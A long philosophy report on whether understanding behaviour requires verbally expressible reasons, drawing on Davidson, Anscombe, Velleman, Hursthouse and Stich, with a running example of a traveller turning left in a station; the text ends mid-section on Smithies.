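# Whether explanations of behaviour must be translatable into verbal reasons to count as understanding

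## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An explanation of behaviour is an account of why an agent (a person, an animal or perhaps a machine) did what it did. Some explanations give the agent's reasons, meaning the considerations it acted on. Others give a different sort of cause, such as a habit or a drug. Philosophers of action, psychologists and cognitive scientists use both, but they disagree about whether understanding behaviour requires finding a reason that the agent could state and accept.

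A small case helps to keep the issues apart. Ana enters a railway station that she has never been in before. She goes left, to a notice board, stands in front of it for a moment, and then goes right, to her platform. Why did she go left? Here are five answers:

- She wanted to learn which platform her train left from.
- She always turns left on entering a building.
- Her visual system registered the edges of the board.
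- The coffee she had just drunk had made her restless.
- She was avoiding a former friend who stood on the right, and she would deny it.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Ana may have wanted to learn the platform and also have drunk too much coffee, and she could hardly have walked up to the board if her visual system had missed its edges. But only some of them are clearly reasons. If we suggested to Ana that she went left to find her platform, or to get away from the friend, we would be suggesting a reason, but it would be odd to suggest the edges as one. The habit and the coffee are less clear, because she might agree that they played a part but object that they were not what she went over there *for*.

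### Where the question comes from

Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, asked how anyone would know whether a machine had understood why it chose to do what it did. They answered with an operational definition, one that ties a word to something an observer can check. Under their definition, a machine understands its own behaviour if it can infer why it acted as it did and communicate that inference when asked. They also built a small artificial agent that solves a simulated maze and then explains its moves in short English sentences.

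The half of the definition about inferring is borrowed from scientific practice. A scientist sets out rival hypotheses, works out what data each predicts, and checks which fits the measurements best. Explaining behaviour in the same way requires hypotheses that each predict a different course of action.

We learn very little from one visit to the station about why Ana turns left, because her habit, her wish to learn the platform and her wish to avoid the friend all predict that turn. If the board were on the right-hand wall, the habit would still predict a left turn, but the wish to learn the platform would predict a right turn. The wish to avoid the friend would still predict a left turn if he were still standing on the right. If the platform were printed on her ticket, the wish to learn it would no longer predict a trip to the board. The coffee helps us predict that she will keep moving,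 but not much about where she will go. The edges predict almost nothing about her destination, though she might walk straight past the board in a dark hall where her eyes could not pick them out.

In a footnote to this comparison with science, Parr and Pezzulo warn that "not all hypotheses represent reasons for doing something", and that the idea of a reason does not follow from the scientific analogy. What matters for their purposes is that one can translate a hypothesis into a verbal explanation that someone can recognise as a reason for the behaviour.

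The warning is a good one. If Ana turned left in twenty stations regardless of where the board hung, the procedure would favour the habit, but it would not distinguish a habit in kind from a wish to find one's train. Parr and Pezzulo work within active inference, on which perception and action both serve to make an agent's observations fit its model of the world. They draw three types of explanation from it, since an agent may act to get what it prefers, to reduce its uncertainty, or because its context biases it towards some actions over others. Their example is a diner who goes to a restaurant because he is hungry, reads the menu to find out what there is, and orders the same meal as last time. Ana's trip to the board would fall under uncertainty, her walk to the platform under preference, and her habit of turning left under contextual bias. A habit can therefore explain behaviour within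 the theory, but this does not settle whether it is a reason.

Parr and Pezzulo do not say whether Ana or the person who asked her has to do the recognising. They say which hypotheses interest them, but they do not claim that nobody can understand behaviour through hypotheses that cannot be translated into verbal reasons. At the end of the paper, they leave open whether their agent "really understands anything". The philosophical question comes from a stronger thesis than any they assert, namely that an explanation of behaviour gives understanding only if someone can put it into words as a reason that the agent could recognise. This report calls that thesis the verbal requirement.

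### Hypotheses, explanations and understanding

A hypothesis about behaviour is a candidate answer to the question of why an agent did something, and it has content only so far as it predicts some actions rather than others. An explanation is an answer somebody gives to that question, and it can be wrong. Which answer is suitable also depends on who is asking. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) gives the example of tulips that died one April. Someone who wonders what happened to them may want to hear that the spring was unusually cold, but someone who already knows this may want to hear that the gardener failed to bring them in. Similarly, a colleague who knows Ana had a train to catch learns little from "she was looking for her platform" and may be more curious about the friend, while her doctor may care only about the coffee.

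The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) starts from the view that to understand something is to grasp connections, in particular how one thing depends on another. This requires more than knowing a single fact. If Ana tells a colleague that she went left because of the board, he can repeat the sentence and may know that it is true. On this view, he understands why she went left if he can also work out what she would have done if the board had hung elsewhere, or if she had already known the platform. A car mechanic shows the same ability when she anticipates how changing one part of an engine she has never seen before will affect the others.

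Understanding in this sense is also different from the *feeling* of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people are often badly wrong about how a bicycle's pedals help to propel it, even though they often think they know. The satisfaction of hearing "ah, the notice board" is therefore weak evidence that the hearer has understood anything about Ana.

### Three senses of "reason"

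The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three meanings of "the reason Ana went left" by the question each answers. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact favours an action. The fact that the board lists the platforms favours going over to it, even if Ana doesn't notice the board and goes the wrong way. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on. Ana's would ordinarily be that the board would show her the platform. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened, whether or not the agent acted on it. The fact that Ana had drunk coffee could be one.

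Alvarez argues that these are roles a reason can play, not separate kinds of thing. The same drop in temperature can be a reason for one gardener to bring in her tulips, the reason for which her neighbour brought his in, and the reason why the tulips left outside died. In Ana's case too, one fact about the board may play every role.

The same consideration may not fill all these roles when a person is mistaken. Suppose the board shows only advertisements. Ana acted in the light of a false consideration, so no fact about train times favoured her detour, and the explanation for it is that she *believed* the board would help. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the light of an infidelity that never took place. Philosophers disagree about what to call a false consideration of this kind. Alvarez calls it a merely apparent reason, while others accept that a person's reason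 can be a false proposition. The choice matters little here, because on either view Ana would cite something about the board, not about her own mind. "Reason" without an adjective will mean a motivating reason, including a false one.

Many facts explain an action without having motivated anyone. In Alvarez's examples, Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous, and Angie misses a party because she forgot about it. Fred does not treat his own generosity as a reason to give, and Angie did not weigh her forgetting before staying at home. Ana's habit of turning left and the coffee seem to explain her behaviour in the same way. But subject matter alone does not determine which of the five hypotheses describe something that motivated her. If Ana had noticed that she was jittery and decided to walk it off, her restlessness would have been her reason for acting.

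"She wanted to learn which platform her train left from" states Ana's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count goals, desires and emotions as motivating reasons, even though they move people to act, and it acknowledges that this usage is somewhat stipulative. Othello's jealousy helps to explain the murder, but his reason is what he supposes Desdemona to have done. Likewise, Ana's reason is the consideration that made the board worth visiting, given her goal. In everyday speech people often don't distinguish the two, which does no harm as long as the consideration can be recovered, but the coffee example as first described has no such consideration.

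The former friend was standing on the right, and if Ana acted on that fact, she saw it as a reason to go left. She may also have had the board in mind. People often act for more than one reason, and sometimes they have two reasons in mind but act on only one. Any theory of what makes a cause into a reason has to account for the last case.

### Four claims in the verbal requirement

The verbal requirement runs together four claims, and it stands in full only if all of them do:

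1. The expressibility claim: a reason must be something that someone can express in words.
2. The recognition claim: the agent must be able to recognise it as its reason.
3. The self-understanding claim: an agent understands its own behaviour only if it can state the reason for it.
4. The observer claim: an observer understands the behaviour only through the agent's reasons.

The expressibility claim is the most modest because it requires only that someone, not necessarily the agent, be able to put the reason into words. Some philosophers suggest that animals and young children act for reasons although they lack the concepts to represent their actions as good. A dog that scratches at the door has no words for what it is doing, but its owner does, so the dog is not a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be a reason that nobody could put into words. Skilled action is the most likely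 place to find one, because skilled people respond to features of a situation that they struggle to describe.

The claim makes being expressible in words a necessary condition for being a reason, but not a sufficient one. All five hypotheses about Ana are already in plain English, and a vision scientist could describe at any length how edges are registered, so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain why that state is not her reason. This is why arguments about internal states that guide behaviour without being reasons bear on both the expressibility claim and the recognition claim.

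Recognition here means that the agent accepts, from her own point of view, that a stated consideration was her reason. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, notes that when people act for a reason they typically know it in a distinctively first-personal way. This allows for exceptions, and Ana's avoidance of her former friend may be one. If she denies avoiding him only out of embarrassment, she is lying and still recognises the reason. A sincere denial is harder to handle, because a defender of the recognition claim then has to say either that the friend was not her reason or that she could come to see that he was. Theories that define a reason partly by the agent's point of view, the debate over how much an agent's agreement or denial proves, and experiments on how accurately people report why they acted all bear on this choice.

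The recognition claim implies the expressibility claim, because an agent can accept a stated consideration only if somebody was able to state it. The converse does not hold, as the example of the dog shows.

The self-understanding claim is closest to Parr and Pezzulo's definition, half of which is communicating the reason when asked. It requires more than recognising the reason, since Ana might be unable to state it unaided and yet agree at once when a companion suggests it. Philosophers of understanding disagree on a related point: Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to an ability to articulate reasons, while Stephen Grimm holds that it can be inarticulate. Cases in which people seem to act for reasons they cannot state challenge the claim directly. Both Parr and Pezzulo's agent and language models that explain their own outputs raise a different worry. They can produce a sentence of the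 right form, but that sentence may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

The observer claim concerns Ana's colleague, not Ana. Suppose he knows nothing of her plans but has watched her turn left in every building they have visited together. He can predict what she will do in the next one and say what would not change it, such as moving the board. If understanding means grasping what depends on what, he seems to have some. Someone who accepts the observer claim must reply that he has understood a regularity in Ana's movements but not yet her action, and must then explain the difference. Arguments about what it is to understand another agent's behaviour bear on that reply. The observer claim could fail even if every reason were expressible and every agent could recognise its own, because the colleague's grasp of the habit does not involve a reason.

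## What makes a cause of behaviour a reason for it

Suppose Ana came into a station knowing that a notice board on the left would show her platform and that her former friend was standing on the right. She saw each fact as a reason to go left, but she went left only to avoid him. If he had not been there, she would have looked for her platform later. The board gave her a reason to go left, but it was not the reason she went. The difference need not lie in what she believed or wanted, because she believed the board would help her and wanted that help.

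The usual answer is that one consideration helped to cause her action and the other did not. Donald Davidson gave this answer in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), and most philosophers of action have followed him. But a thought can cause behaviour without being a reason for it, as when the memory of an embarrassing remark makes someone blush. A causal theory therefore has to explain what else makes a thought a reason. G. E. M. Anscombe, who published a few years before Davidson, held that reasons are not causes of action at all.

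### Davidson's primary reasons

Davidson calls what explains an action in the agent's own terms a "primary reason". A primary reason combines a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Pro-attitudes include wants, urges, moral convictions and anything else that inclines a person towards such actions. Ana wants to keep away from her former friend, and she believes that going left will do that.

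This pair shows us the action as the agent saw it. For Davidson, a reason explains an action in the relevant way only if it shows us what attracted the agent to it, some feature he saw in it or "thought he saw". The agent can be mistaken, so Ana can have a primary reason for walking up to a board that shows only advertisements. Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. If a man turns on the light and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is outside, his wish for light is his reason for turning on the light but not for alerting the burglar, even though he did both with one movement of his finger.

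A primary reason is a pair of mental states, whereas a motivating reason, as defined earlier, is a consideration such as the friend's being on the right. Translating between the two is often easy, since the consideration tends to be part of what the agent believes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, suggests causalists could say that the agent's *having* a reason causes the action, without attributing strange powers to facts about boards and friends. But not everyone thinks the translation is harmless. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of an action.

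Davidson argues for the causal half of his theory from the fact that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. In Capraru's example, Amelie has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, but some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If they passed the tax to benefit their shares, a minister who cites obesity has not explained why they passed it, though he may cite something true that he believes and approves of. Many of Davidson's opponents, influenced by Wittgenstein's contrast between reasons and causes, denied that "because" was causal here. Davidson challenged them to say what else it could mean.

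Capraru reports that non-causalists have since offered answers. Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying an action determines the reason for it. Amelie travels to meet Carol if, while travelling, she intends to meet Carol by doing so, whether or not the intention caused the trip. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that Amelie's trip has a purpose, and that facts about purposes do not reduce to facts about causes.

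Capraru accepts that these replies meet the original challenge and replaces it with another. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can use their reasons to predict their actions. This is easy to explain if having a reason tends to produce the action, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson answers a closely related question by saying that agents don't try to do things without some objective, and that this is simply a fundamental fact about them. Capraru finds this unsatisfying, and I think most readers will agree, since this fact is what needed explaining.

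However, the argument from prediction mainly supports what Capraru calls basic causalism, the view that the reasons why we act are among the causes of our actions. He distinguishes this from essential causalism, the view that causation *makes* something the reason why we acted. Even if reasons are always causes, something else could make them reasons. Essential causalism is the view that matters for telling reasons apart from other causes, such as habits and coffee, and Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for it.

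In a 1973 example, Donald Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They have the right content to be his reason, because they show something attractive about letting go, and they cause his hand to open. But he did not let go for that reason, or intentionally. A second climber with the same want and belief could open his hand on purpose.

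Philosophers call the first climber's case a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that the belief and the pro-attitude must cause the action "in the right way", but he became pessimistic about saying what that way is.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, started with a question that other people can put to the agent, rather than with what happens before the action. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" for this reason. On Anscombe's view, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. This looks circular as an account of what a reason is. Anscombe saw the danger and marked out the relevant sense partly by describing how an agent can refuse the question.

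One way to refuse the question "Why?" is to say "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines spraying a lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. A neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, and he is horrified to learn that he is. He was spraying the lawn intentionally, and he can say why, but he was not intentionally spraying grass killer. As with Davidson's burglar, whether someone has a reason depends on how we describe what he is doing.

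The question also does not apply to involuntary movements. Anscombe's example is the jerk the whole body sometimes gives as one falls asleep. The sleeper knows without looking that she jerked, but she has no such knowledge of why. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it, as one might notice oneself humming.

An answer to "why?" may give evidence or a cause when the questioner wanted a reason. Suppose a man says he will go for a run tomorrow, and when we ask why, he replies that he always gives in when his sister nags him. He has given us grounds for expecting a run, but he has not said what is worthwhile about running. He is predicting his behaviour as an observer might, not expressing an intention.

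An action can be intentional without being done for a reason. Someone who says he did something "for no particular reason" has still answered the question "Why?", and Anscombe compares this to answering "none" when asked how much money is in his pocket. She adds that in some cases we could not understand a man who said he had no particular reason, and that if nobody ever gave any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist. She classes "I don't know why I did it" as an intermediate case, where the action is voluntary but not intentional.

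On her account, a mental cause is what someone would mention if we asked what produced an action, thought or feeling. It may be something he saw or heard, or an idea that came into his mind. If a man knocks a cup off the table because something startled him, the thing that startled him is a mental cause. He knows what made him jump without observing himself or doing an experiment, just as immediately as Ana knows that she went left to avoid her friend. So a person can recognise at once, and correctly, what made him do something, and still not have given a reason. This is a problem for the view that first-person recognition alone separates reasons from other causes.

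Anscombe distinguishes reasons from mere causes most clearly in her discussion of revenge. "I killed him because he killed my brother" refers to a past event, just as "I jumped because of the bang" does. But the avenger thinks of his brother's death as a harm and of his own action as a harm done in return, whereas a man who breaks a cup when a noise startles him need not think of the noise as good or bad, or of breaking the cup as a response to it. Anscombe didn't claim that the line is always sharp. "I put it down because he told me to" might describe someone who considered an instruction and obeyed it, or someone who dropped the thing when a voice barked at him, and many cases fall in between.

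A causalist could agree with most of this and add that the avenger's thoughts caused the killing, but Anscombe rejected that addition. She later wrote that any causal connection we could recognise between the climber's state of mind and the opening of his hand would be "wrong", because we could still ask whether he let go for the sake of getting rid of the weight. On Singh's reconstruction, a reason is part of an action's structure, which comes from the agent's understanding of what he is doing. If someone waves his hand and understands himself as getting your attention by waving, then getting your attention is why he is waving. The climber whose nerve failed did not understand himself as doing anything with his grip, so the question of a reason does not arise.

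This handles the climber, but makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong about why she acted. Suppose Ana thinks of herself as going to look at the board as she hurries away from her former friend. If her understanding settles why she acted, she went to look at the board, even if she would have gone the same way towards a blank wall. Singh mentions Sarah Paul's argument that theories like Anscombe's face their own version of the deviance problem, and the difficulty seems real to me.

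Anscombe did allow for checks on what an agent says about herself. She held that someone can be doing one thing in order to bring about another only if he would treat admitting that it won't work as incompatible with that intention. If we told Ana that the board was blank and she kept walking, we would have grounds to doubt her claim that she was going there to find her platform. Anscombe also discussed a man who pumps poisoned water into a house and insists that he was only doing his job, and she asked whether a person can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. But she still denied that an agent could have a reason without knowing of it.

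### Reflexes, hormones, moods and habits

The two accounts agree that simple reflexes are not done for a reason, but on different grounds. If you touch a hot pan, your hand draws back before you have thought about it. You want to avoid burns and believe that moving your hand away will help, so you have a primary reason for the movement. But on Davidson's account, that reason is not why your hand moved, because the want and the belief did not cause the movement. Without his argument from "because", the reflex would count as an action done for that reason. Anscombe would class the reflex as involuntary.

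A hormone can explain behaviour in two ways. If a patient with an overactive thyroid paces up and down, the hormone makes her restless but has no content that could count in favour of pacing, and she may have learned of its role only from a doctor. Ana's coffee worked the same way in the original example. Hormones also help to make people hungry before meals, but a hungry person who walks to the kitchen has an ordinary primary reason, which is that she wants to eat and believes there is food there. The hormone is then a cause of her having that reason. "It was only hormones" is often a bad argument against someone's reasons because it confuses what produced a desire with what the person did in light of it.

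Moods are harder to classify. Someone in a foul mood who snaps at a colleague may say that the colleague was late again. The lateness may really have been his reason, even if he would have let it go on a better day. The mood then affected which considerations mattered to him and how much. But he may also have snapped without any thought of the lateness, in which case the mood is no more a reason than the thyroid was. An observer who knows only that he was in a bad mood cannot tell which happened.

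On Davidson's account, whether Ana's habit of turning left gives a reason for her behaviour depends on whether some pro-attitude and belief lie behind it. A commuter who turns left every morning without thinking may still be doing so to catch his train. Capraru allows that habitual actions have different causal chains behind them from deliberate ones, and that this difference doesn't make them less rational. But if Ana turns left in every building, regardless of what is there, it is hard to find anything she believes about left turns that would make them attractive.

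Anscombe's test, by contrast, depends on what Ana would say if asked why she was turning left. If she replied "Was I?", she would be refusing the question, and her turn would not be intentional under that description. If she replied "No particular reason", she would be accepting the question, and she would have turned left intentionally but for no reason. The habit is not her reason in either case. So on both Davidson's and Anscombe's accounts, an explanation that cites what Parr and Pezzulo call contextual bias can be correct and easy to put into words without giving a reason.

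### The unnoticed wish

David Velleman described a more troubling case in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, his replies become sharper, and the two part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks.

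The man wanted to end the friendship, and we can suppose he also had whatever unnoticed beliefs Davidson's account requires, such as the belief that harsh words would end it. This desire and these beliefs caused him to shout in the ordinary way, and nothing unnerved him. If the right sort of belief and desire, causing an action in the ordinary way, are enough for a reason, then he shouted in order to end the friendship. Yet Velleman thinks the man could fairly say that his resentment was speaking, not him.

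Anscombe would reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone had asked the man during the quarrel why he was ending the friendship, he would have said he wasn't. She denied that someone in such a case has a reason "if only he knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuades him to accept something as his reason. Singh notes that this is far from the current consensus, which holds that careful reflection can reveal what we were really doing. Davidson's account fits the consensus better, because beliefs and desires can move people who are unaware of them.

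Velleman wanted to keep the causal theory and add what he thought was missing from it, the agent's participation. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that an agent takes part in his action when he has a second-order desire to be moved by the desire he acts on. But Gary Watson pointed out that a person can be as estranged from a second-order desire as from any other. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that the agent cannot step back from, and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. For him, reasons are considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who performs it, so this amounts to a desire to do what makes sense. Anyone who steps back and asks whether to be moved by this desire is looking for a reason, and so is already moved by it.

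In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) imagines that you are crying uncontrollably, then get a hold of yourself and settle down to have a good cry. Your tears may look the same throughout, but the later crying comes from more than grief, because you are now aware of your grief and see crying as what it makes sense to do. Velleman says that this makes the later crying your action. The quarrelling man is like you in the first stage, since his wish to end the friendship governed what he said without involving any view of his about what it made sense to do.

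An obvious objection is that Velleman adds another desire to a theory whose problem was that desires can cause behaviour without the agent's participation. If the wish to end a friendship can operate unnoticed, the wish to make sense to oneself might also operate unnoticed. Velleman can reply that an agent who loses this second desire can no longer act at all, whereas one who loses the wish to end a friendship still can. But he seems to waver between two accounts of the desire. If it is a desire to act for the *best* reasons, then people who smoke against their own better judgement do not take part in their own smoking, which is hard to believe. If it is only a desire to act for *some* reason, it can't explain how the agent decides between conflicting reasons.

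The man did not take full part in ending the friendship, but he may still have had a reason for shouting. He may well have shouted because his friend had just said something insulting. I find it more natural to say that he acted for that reason, while another state, which was not his reason, shaped how he acted on it. Someone who accepts unconscious reasons will say that both were his reasons. The causal facts are the same on either description, so learning more of them would not settle the disagreement.

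### The photograph

Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) described the opposite kind of action. In a wave of hatred for someone, a woman tears at a photograph of that person and gouges out the eyes. Unlike the quarrelling man, she knows what she is doing. But she does not believe that it will hurt the person in the picture, and she need not expect to feel better afterwards. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, summarise Hursthouse's view of such "arational actions" in three claims: they are intentional, the agent does not do them for a reason, and the best explanation of them is that she was in the grip of an emotion, not that she had some belief and desire.

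Defenders of the belief-desire model, among them Michael Smith and Peter Goldie, have tried to find a belief and a desire that explain her action. The simplest candidate is that she wanted to gouge the eyes out of the photograph and believed that she could do so by moving her fingers in a certain way. This is probably true, but such a pair accompanies nearly everything anyone does on purpose. It shows that she meant to do it, but not what appealed to her about doing it. Scarantino and Nielsen go further and argue that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions.

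One could instead say that the action did have a purpose, to give her hatred a fitting outward form. That is plausible for someone who takes care to lay the right flowers on a grave, but much less so for someone in a rage, who has no such standard in mind.

Anscombe's test handles this case better, because it already allows for intentional actions without a reason. But if we asked the woman why she was doing it, she would be unlikely to say "no particular reason" and would instead say "because I hate her". Anscombe counted answers like "out of friendship" as giving a motive, because they invite us to see the action in a certain light, and she would presumably treat hatred the same way. Hursthouse would reply that hatred makes the action intelligible without being anything the woman saw in its favour. In the terminology used so far, Hursthouse is right, because the woman's hatred is an emotion,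 and the considerations behind it, such as a betrayal, might seem to her to favour harming the person but hardly to favour harming a piece of paper.

The woman can therefore state an explanation and recognises it as correct. It is far more illuminating than one about coffee or hormones, but it does not mention a motivating reason. A definition of reasons as whatever agents can say and accept about their own behaviour would still have to count it as a reason.

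### Guidance and taking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a motivating reason as one that the agent takes to favour her action and that guides her in acting. This suggests two further conditions that could strengthen the causal theory.

A consideration guides an action if the agent's behaviour keeps responding to it. Ana goes left because her former friend is on the right, and if he crossed the hall, she would change direction. The two climbers differ in this way. Suppose the man on the rope finds a foothold and takes his own weight just as the hand above him begins to open. The climber who is letting go on purpose no longer needs to, and he can tighten his grip again. The unnerved climber's hand goes on opening, because his fear is not adjusting the movement to fit what he wanted. Several recent causalists whom Singh cites, including Ralph Wedgwood and John Hyman, try to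 say what the right kind of causation is by appealing to the agent's dispositions.

I think this is the most promising treatment of the climber, but causes that aren't reasons can also guide behaviour. The quarrelling man's resentment could have guided him closely, leading him to choose the most hurtful remark and drop any line of attack that seemed to be failing. States below the level of belief also guide behaviour. Ana's visual system adjusts her steps to the edge of the board as she approaches it, but nobody thinks the edge as her visual system registers it is her reason for going there.

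The other condition seems to exclude such states, because it is Ana, not her visual system, who takes something to favour going left. But meeting this condition is not enough, since the unnerved climber also sees something in favour of letting go, which is what horrifies him. The agent must act *because* she takes the consideration to favour the action, and this requirement threatens to start a regress.

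Suppose that taking is a judgement, so that Ana judges that her former friend's being on the right favours going left. She could have this judgement in mind without acting on it, as in the notice board example. If acting on it requires a further judgement, that it and the friend's position together favour going left, then acting on that judgement requires another, and so on without end, so she never acts on any of them. Lewis Carroll made the parallel point about logic in 1895. His Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion, however many times Achilles adds a further premise saying that the conclusion follows from those already accepted. Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" for inference faces a similar regress.

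A second regress concerns the grounds of the judgement. People usually judge for reasons. If judging for a reason also requires taking that reason to support the judgement, then Ana's first judgement requires another, and so on.

The best way out of the regress is to deny that taking something to favour an action is a separate judgement. On this view, Ana's taking her former friend's position to favour going left consists in how she acts on it. She goes left while he is on the right, would see no point in it if he had gone home, and would treat "he's on the left today" as a reason to go the other way. She need not have thought any of this beforehand. Anscombe's account avoids the regress similarly, because it treats the agent's understanding as part of the action, so no further link between them is needed.

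This solution is a problem for anyone who holds that reasons must be transparent to the agent. It would be natural to suppose that Ana could report a judgement that a consideration favours her action. But if taking it to favour the action consists in how she responds to it, she may do this without being able to say so, and even while sincerely denying it. Requiring a judgement also seems too strong for animals, and for people like Huckleberry Finn, who seem to respond to good reasons without judging them to be good. However, the weaker condition separates reasons from other guiding states less cleanly. Ana's visual system also responds to the edge of the board, and a defender of the weaker condition must explain why that response doesn't count as taking the edge to favour a step to the side.

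## Internal states that guide behaviour without being reasons

The state of Ana's visual system that registers the edge of the notice board carries accurate information and helps steer her feet, but she does not act in light of that information. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gives the best-known account of what such states lack. The paper is about belief rather than action, but its account also bears on reasons, because people ordinarily act on considerations they believe.

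### Grammar, dots and pupils

If a pig walks into view a few metres away, you come to believe that there is a pig nearby. Many philosophers hold that you do not infer this from anything else you believe. But after light reaches your eyes, other psychological states help to cause the belief without being beliefs themselves. Stich calls these states "subdoxastic".

Grammar is one example. After seeing a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, someone with no training in the subject can sort new ones with impressive consistency. If you ask how she knew that a new sentence was grammatical, she won't be able to say. Her judgement plausibly draws on states that store information about her language and that developed as she learned to talk. Stich supposes for the sake of the example that these states store rules, though he suspects that real speakers do not store grammar that way.

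The second example comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception, which used random patterns of black and white dots in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The pattern looks flat when each eye sees an identical copy. When part of one copy is shifted sideways, that part seems to stand in front of or behind the rest, depending on whether the shift is towards the nose or the ear. Random dots contain no perspective or shading, so the difference between the two eyes' images (binocular disparity) must be enough to produce the appearance of depth. The viewer believes that some dots look closer but cannot say why, although something in her visual system has measured the disparity.

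E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, identical except that her pupils were larger in one. The men regularly found that photograph more attractive. They could not explain their preference and generally could not point to any specific difference between the pictures.

### Access and inferential integration

According to Stich, people are reluctant to call these states beliefs for two reasons. One is that people have access to what they believe. If you ask a cooperative adult whether something she believes is true, she will generally say yes. Someone who is paralysed or wants to mislead you will not say so, but the question will still tend to bring the answer to mind.

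Speakers have no conscious access to the rules of their grammar. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be far less work if they did. Similarly, viewers of Julesz's random-dot stereograms are aware of how near the dots look but not of any disparity between the images in their two eyes.

Unconscious beliefs seem to be an exception. Stich accommodates them by counting a belief as accessible if the person would become aware of it were they normal, suitably placed, and free of any psychological mechanism that blocked the usual route from belief to awareness. A repressed belief meets this condition. In the case of binocular disparity, nothing suggests that such a route exists. Stich allows that evidence of a block might persuade us to reclassify an apparently subdoxastic state as a belief. Such evidence is necessary because otherwise anyone could defend any supposed belief by imagining a hidden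 obstacle.

Hess's photographs are harder to classify by this test, since some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich suggests that such a question would prompt a man to form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the state that was already there, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she had all along.

He describes the case this way because of the other mark of belief, inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose a linguist believes that her language has a certain rule, and that if it does, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She is likely to conclude that he is. An ordinary speaker may store the same rule and share the linguist's belief about what would follow from it, but will not draw the conclusion.

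The visual state that registers disparity is at least as isolated. It can lead to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene, but little else. But someone who *believed* that a dot fell slightly closer to the nose in her left eye could use that belief in almost any argument. She could also have acquired the belief by reading an instrument or trusting a friend, whereas she probably could not reach the visual state by inference from any belief.

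The same holds for Hess's men. If one of them came to believe that the woman's earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph, he would probably not infer that several of her features were larger unless he first came to believe that her pupils were.

If taking a consideration to favour an action consists in how one responds to it, integration helps show which responses count. Ana's visual system responds to the edge of the board in only a few fixed ways, whereas her response to the man on the right draws on whatever else she believes and wants. If she hears that her former friend has moved abroad, or decides to make up with him, she will no longer see any point in going left. The difference is one of degree, so some states may not clearly belong to either kind.

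### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman had defended a view that eliminates this distinction. In *Thought* (1973), he observed that people judge distance from cues such as overlapping surfaces and texture gradients, and that it is as natural to call this inference as it is to say that a computer infers. Because how things look is already a product of such inference, Harman traced its data back to the stimulation of the senses. He saw some reason to say that a perceiver believes these stimulations, since she uses them as one uses beliefs in inference.

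But what would she believe? Most people know nothing about their retinal nerves, so she can hardly believe that one is firing in a certain way. Harman answered that the stimulations are representations, but are not *about* stimulations. We cannot easily put them into words, and he thought there might be no sentence equivalent to them.

Stich agrees that inference may well extend down to the retina, and he regards this as an empirical question about how closely perception resembles ordinary reasoning. But he gives up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference, which lets him assign ordinary contents to subdoxastic states. When someone views one of Julesz's stereograms, for example, the state represents a dot as lying further towards the nose in one eye than in the other. That content can be put into words. It seemed inexpressible only because Harman wanted a sentence that would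 also be true after the words "she believes that".

The choice between extending "belief", as Harman does, and extending "inference", as Stich does, is about more than words. If we followed Harman, we would need a new term for the states we now call beliefs, because they would still be accessible and integrated in a way that retinal stimulations are not. Stich has the stronger position, which matters for the verbal requirement. Harman's view suggests that perceptual states fail to be reasons because nobody can put them into words. If Stich is right, words for them are available, so their failure to be reasons must have another explanation.

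### When the two marks come apart

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but he did not explain why. Declan Smithies wrote a post about his 2019 book under the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, and argues there that access alone is the mark of belief.

Smithies starts from a difference in rational standards. Someone who believes two contradictory things is open to criticism, but a linguist who believes that English lacks a rule her own language system stores is merely wrong about English. He explains this difference by identifying belief with a disposition to judge consciously that something is so when you consider the question. A subdoxastic state, such as the stored rule, gives you no such disposition. If the linguist later changes her mind on the evidence, her judgement will match the stored rule without expressing it.

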